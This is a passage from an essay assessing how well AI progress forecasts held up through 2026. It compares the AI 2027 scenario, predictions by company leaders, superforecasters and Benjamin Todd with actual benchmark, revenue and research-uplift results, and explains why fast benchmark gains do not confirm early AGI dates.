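In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with actual results, using quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and how much AI sped up research. They found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to 75%. Todd gives a pace of 70–90%, citing the August update by Lifland and colleagues.

If progress continues at a constant pace, these percentages imply a delay of three months to a year. The scenario was published in April 2025 and places the arrival of a superhuman coder 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become 35, and the coder would arrive in March 2028. At 75% it would arrive in November 2027, and at 70–90% between June 2027 and January 2028.

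A single percentage also hides how much the results differ, and it depends on how much weight each one is given. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The group itself estimated that actual research uplift early in 2026 was only 17% of the scenario's figure.

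Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, should count for a lot because the scenario's later dates depend on it. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. The rough calculation from METR's November findings gave a factor of 2.5 at Anthropic. If that is right, uplift had gone from being the measure furthest behind the scenario to nearly catching up within the year. But the estimate depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

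As Todd notes, the scenario also depicted the outcome its creators considered most likely (the mode), not their median forecast. In a lopsided forecast like this, the mode usually comes earlier than the median. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 when the scenario came out, so he expected a somewhat slower pace than *AI 2027* describes.

### Developers' deadlines

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the first claim as "False in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of programming work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably reads the claim as covering only Anthropic's own code and takes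 4.5 months as its median. The claim looks substantially worse if it covers all professional programming, and Amodei had not limited it to Anthropic.

Amodei's forecast was too early even on the charitable reading. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after he made the forecast. That share was still short of 90%, after more than three times Redwood's 4.5 months. But it was up from less than about 5% before February 2025, so Amodei was right that a very large change was coming.

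Elon Musk's forecast of April 2024 missed by a wider margin. He said AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". Asked the following month how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). No such system had appeared by the end of 2025 or by the end of April 2026. "Probably" allows for a miss, but he gave no numerical probability to score.

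Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as missed. The word "may" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, and some programmers did use agents in 2025, but Karpathy's view that coding agents basically didn't work until December supports counting it as missed. Altman did better that June, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". The mathematical results suggest that he was right, if enough of them hold up.

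AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. This score is not a fair measure of how accurate AI forecasts are, because the ledger deliberately selects the loudest claims and uses language models to check its verdicts. It counts Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes the idea that hospitals would stop needing radiologists, but it doesn't directly test whether a program could read scans better than they do.

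The only one of these forecasts that succeeded was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had put the probability at at least 16%, so he had not predicted that it would happen, but he was much closer than the superforecasters.

### Who was too slow

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared these groups' forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that the public and superforecasters had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

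He scores his own forecasts in the same article and chose which questions to discuss. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges, and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, predicted much slower progress than occurred. Both tests consist of problems with answers that a computer can check, the area where models have improved most, so the two misses largely reflect the same error. He also includes forecasts that he and others got right, such as that AI would have little effect on employment or GDP so far, but a different choice of questions could have made the experts look better.

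His conclusion about the experts doesn't depend on his scoring, because the Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in its panel. His conclusion about company leaders is harder to check, because that would take a complete list of their dated predictions, including the forgotten ones, and a rule for scoring words like "may" and "probably". The rule of thumb also fits some statements much better than others. Amodei's 90% may have been reached within about 18 months, at least at Anthropic, but the AGI Musk predicted for "next year" was a full year late by the end of 2026 if he meant 2025.

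Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. If a model's odds of solving a problem double at each step, a score of 2% becomes about 4%, 10% becomes 18%, and 50% becomes 67%. Someone who sees a two-point rise at the bottom of this curve and expects the same rise next time will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

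### Why fast benchmarks don't confirm an early date

A date for AGI that starts from a benchmark has two parts:

date of AGI = date the benchmark is passed + remaining gap

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expects models to master a hard set of problems in 2028 and expects AGI in 2030. Models master the problems in 2026, but AGI doesn't arrive until 2035 because it requires something the problems didn't test, such as learning on the job. The benchmark forecast was two years too late and the AGI forecast was five years too early. The forecaster couldn't have known from the benchmark result that the AGI forecast was too early.

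By the end of 2025, the best model scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the level of human experts. Forecasters who expected fast progress had predicted 1.1, very close to the result. But passing the human level on RE-Bench did not mean that AI could replace researchers. Almost a year later, METR found that AI at Anthropic was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's tasks are much cleaner than real research, which involves millions of lines of code and slow feedback.

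The AI Digest survey allows a more direct test of whether accurate benchmark forecasts support early dates for AGI. If they did, people who expected AGI early should have scored better. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under the likelihood argument used for scoring forecasts, a result that is equally likely under both views is not evidence for either.

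Forecasters can agree about how quickly benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how close high scores are to AGI. Eli Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. The rise in FrontierMath scores to 94% is therefore little evidence against Erdil's view. It is much stronger evidence against the view of someone who predicted 2050 because they expected models to struggle with FrontierMath problems until the 2030s. That person should move their date earlier unless they have another reason for it.

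Revenue is somewhat better evidence about the remaining gap to AGI than benchmark scores are, because customers don't pay for scores alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who forecast early AGI expect, but more useful only as fast as people who forecast late AGI expect. The revenue results count against his claim about usefulness, because sales grew faster than even the early forecasters predicted. But customers can pay billions for a programming assistant that still needs a programmer, so revenue can also exceed forecasts while the gap to AGI remains large.
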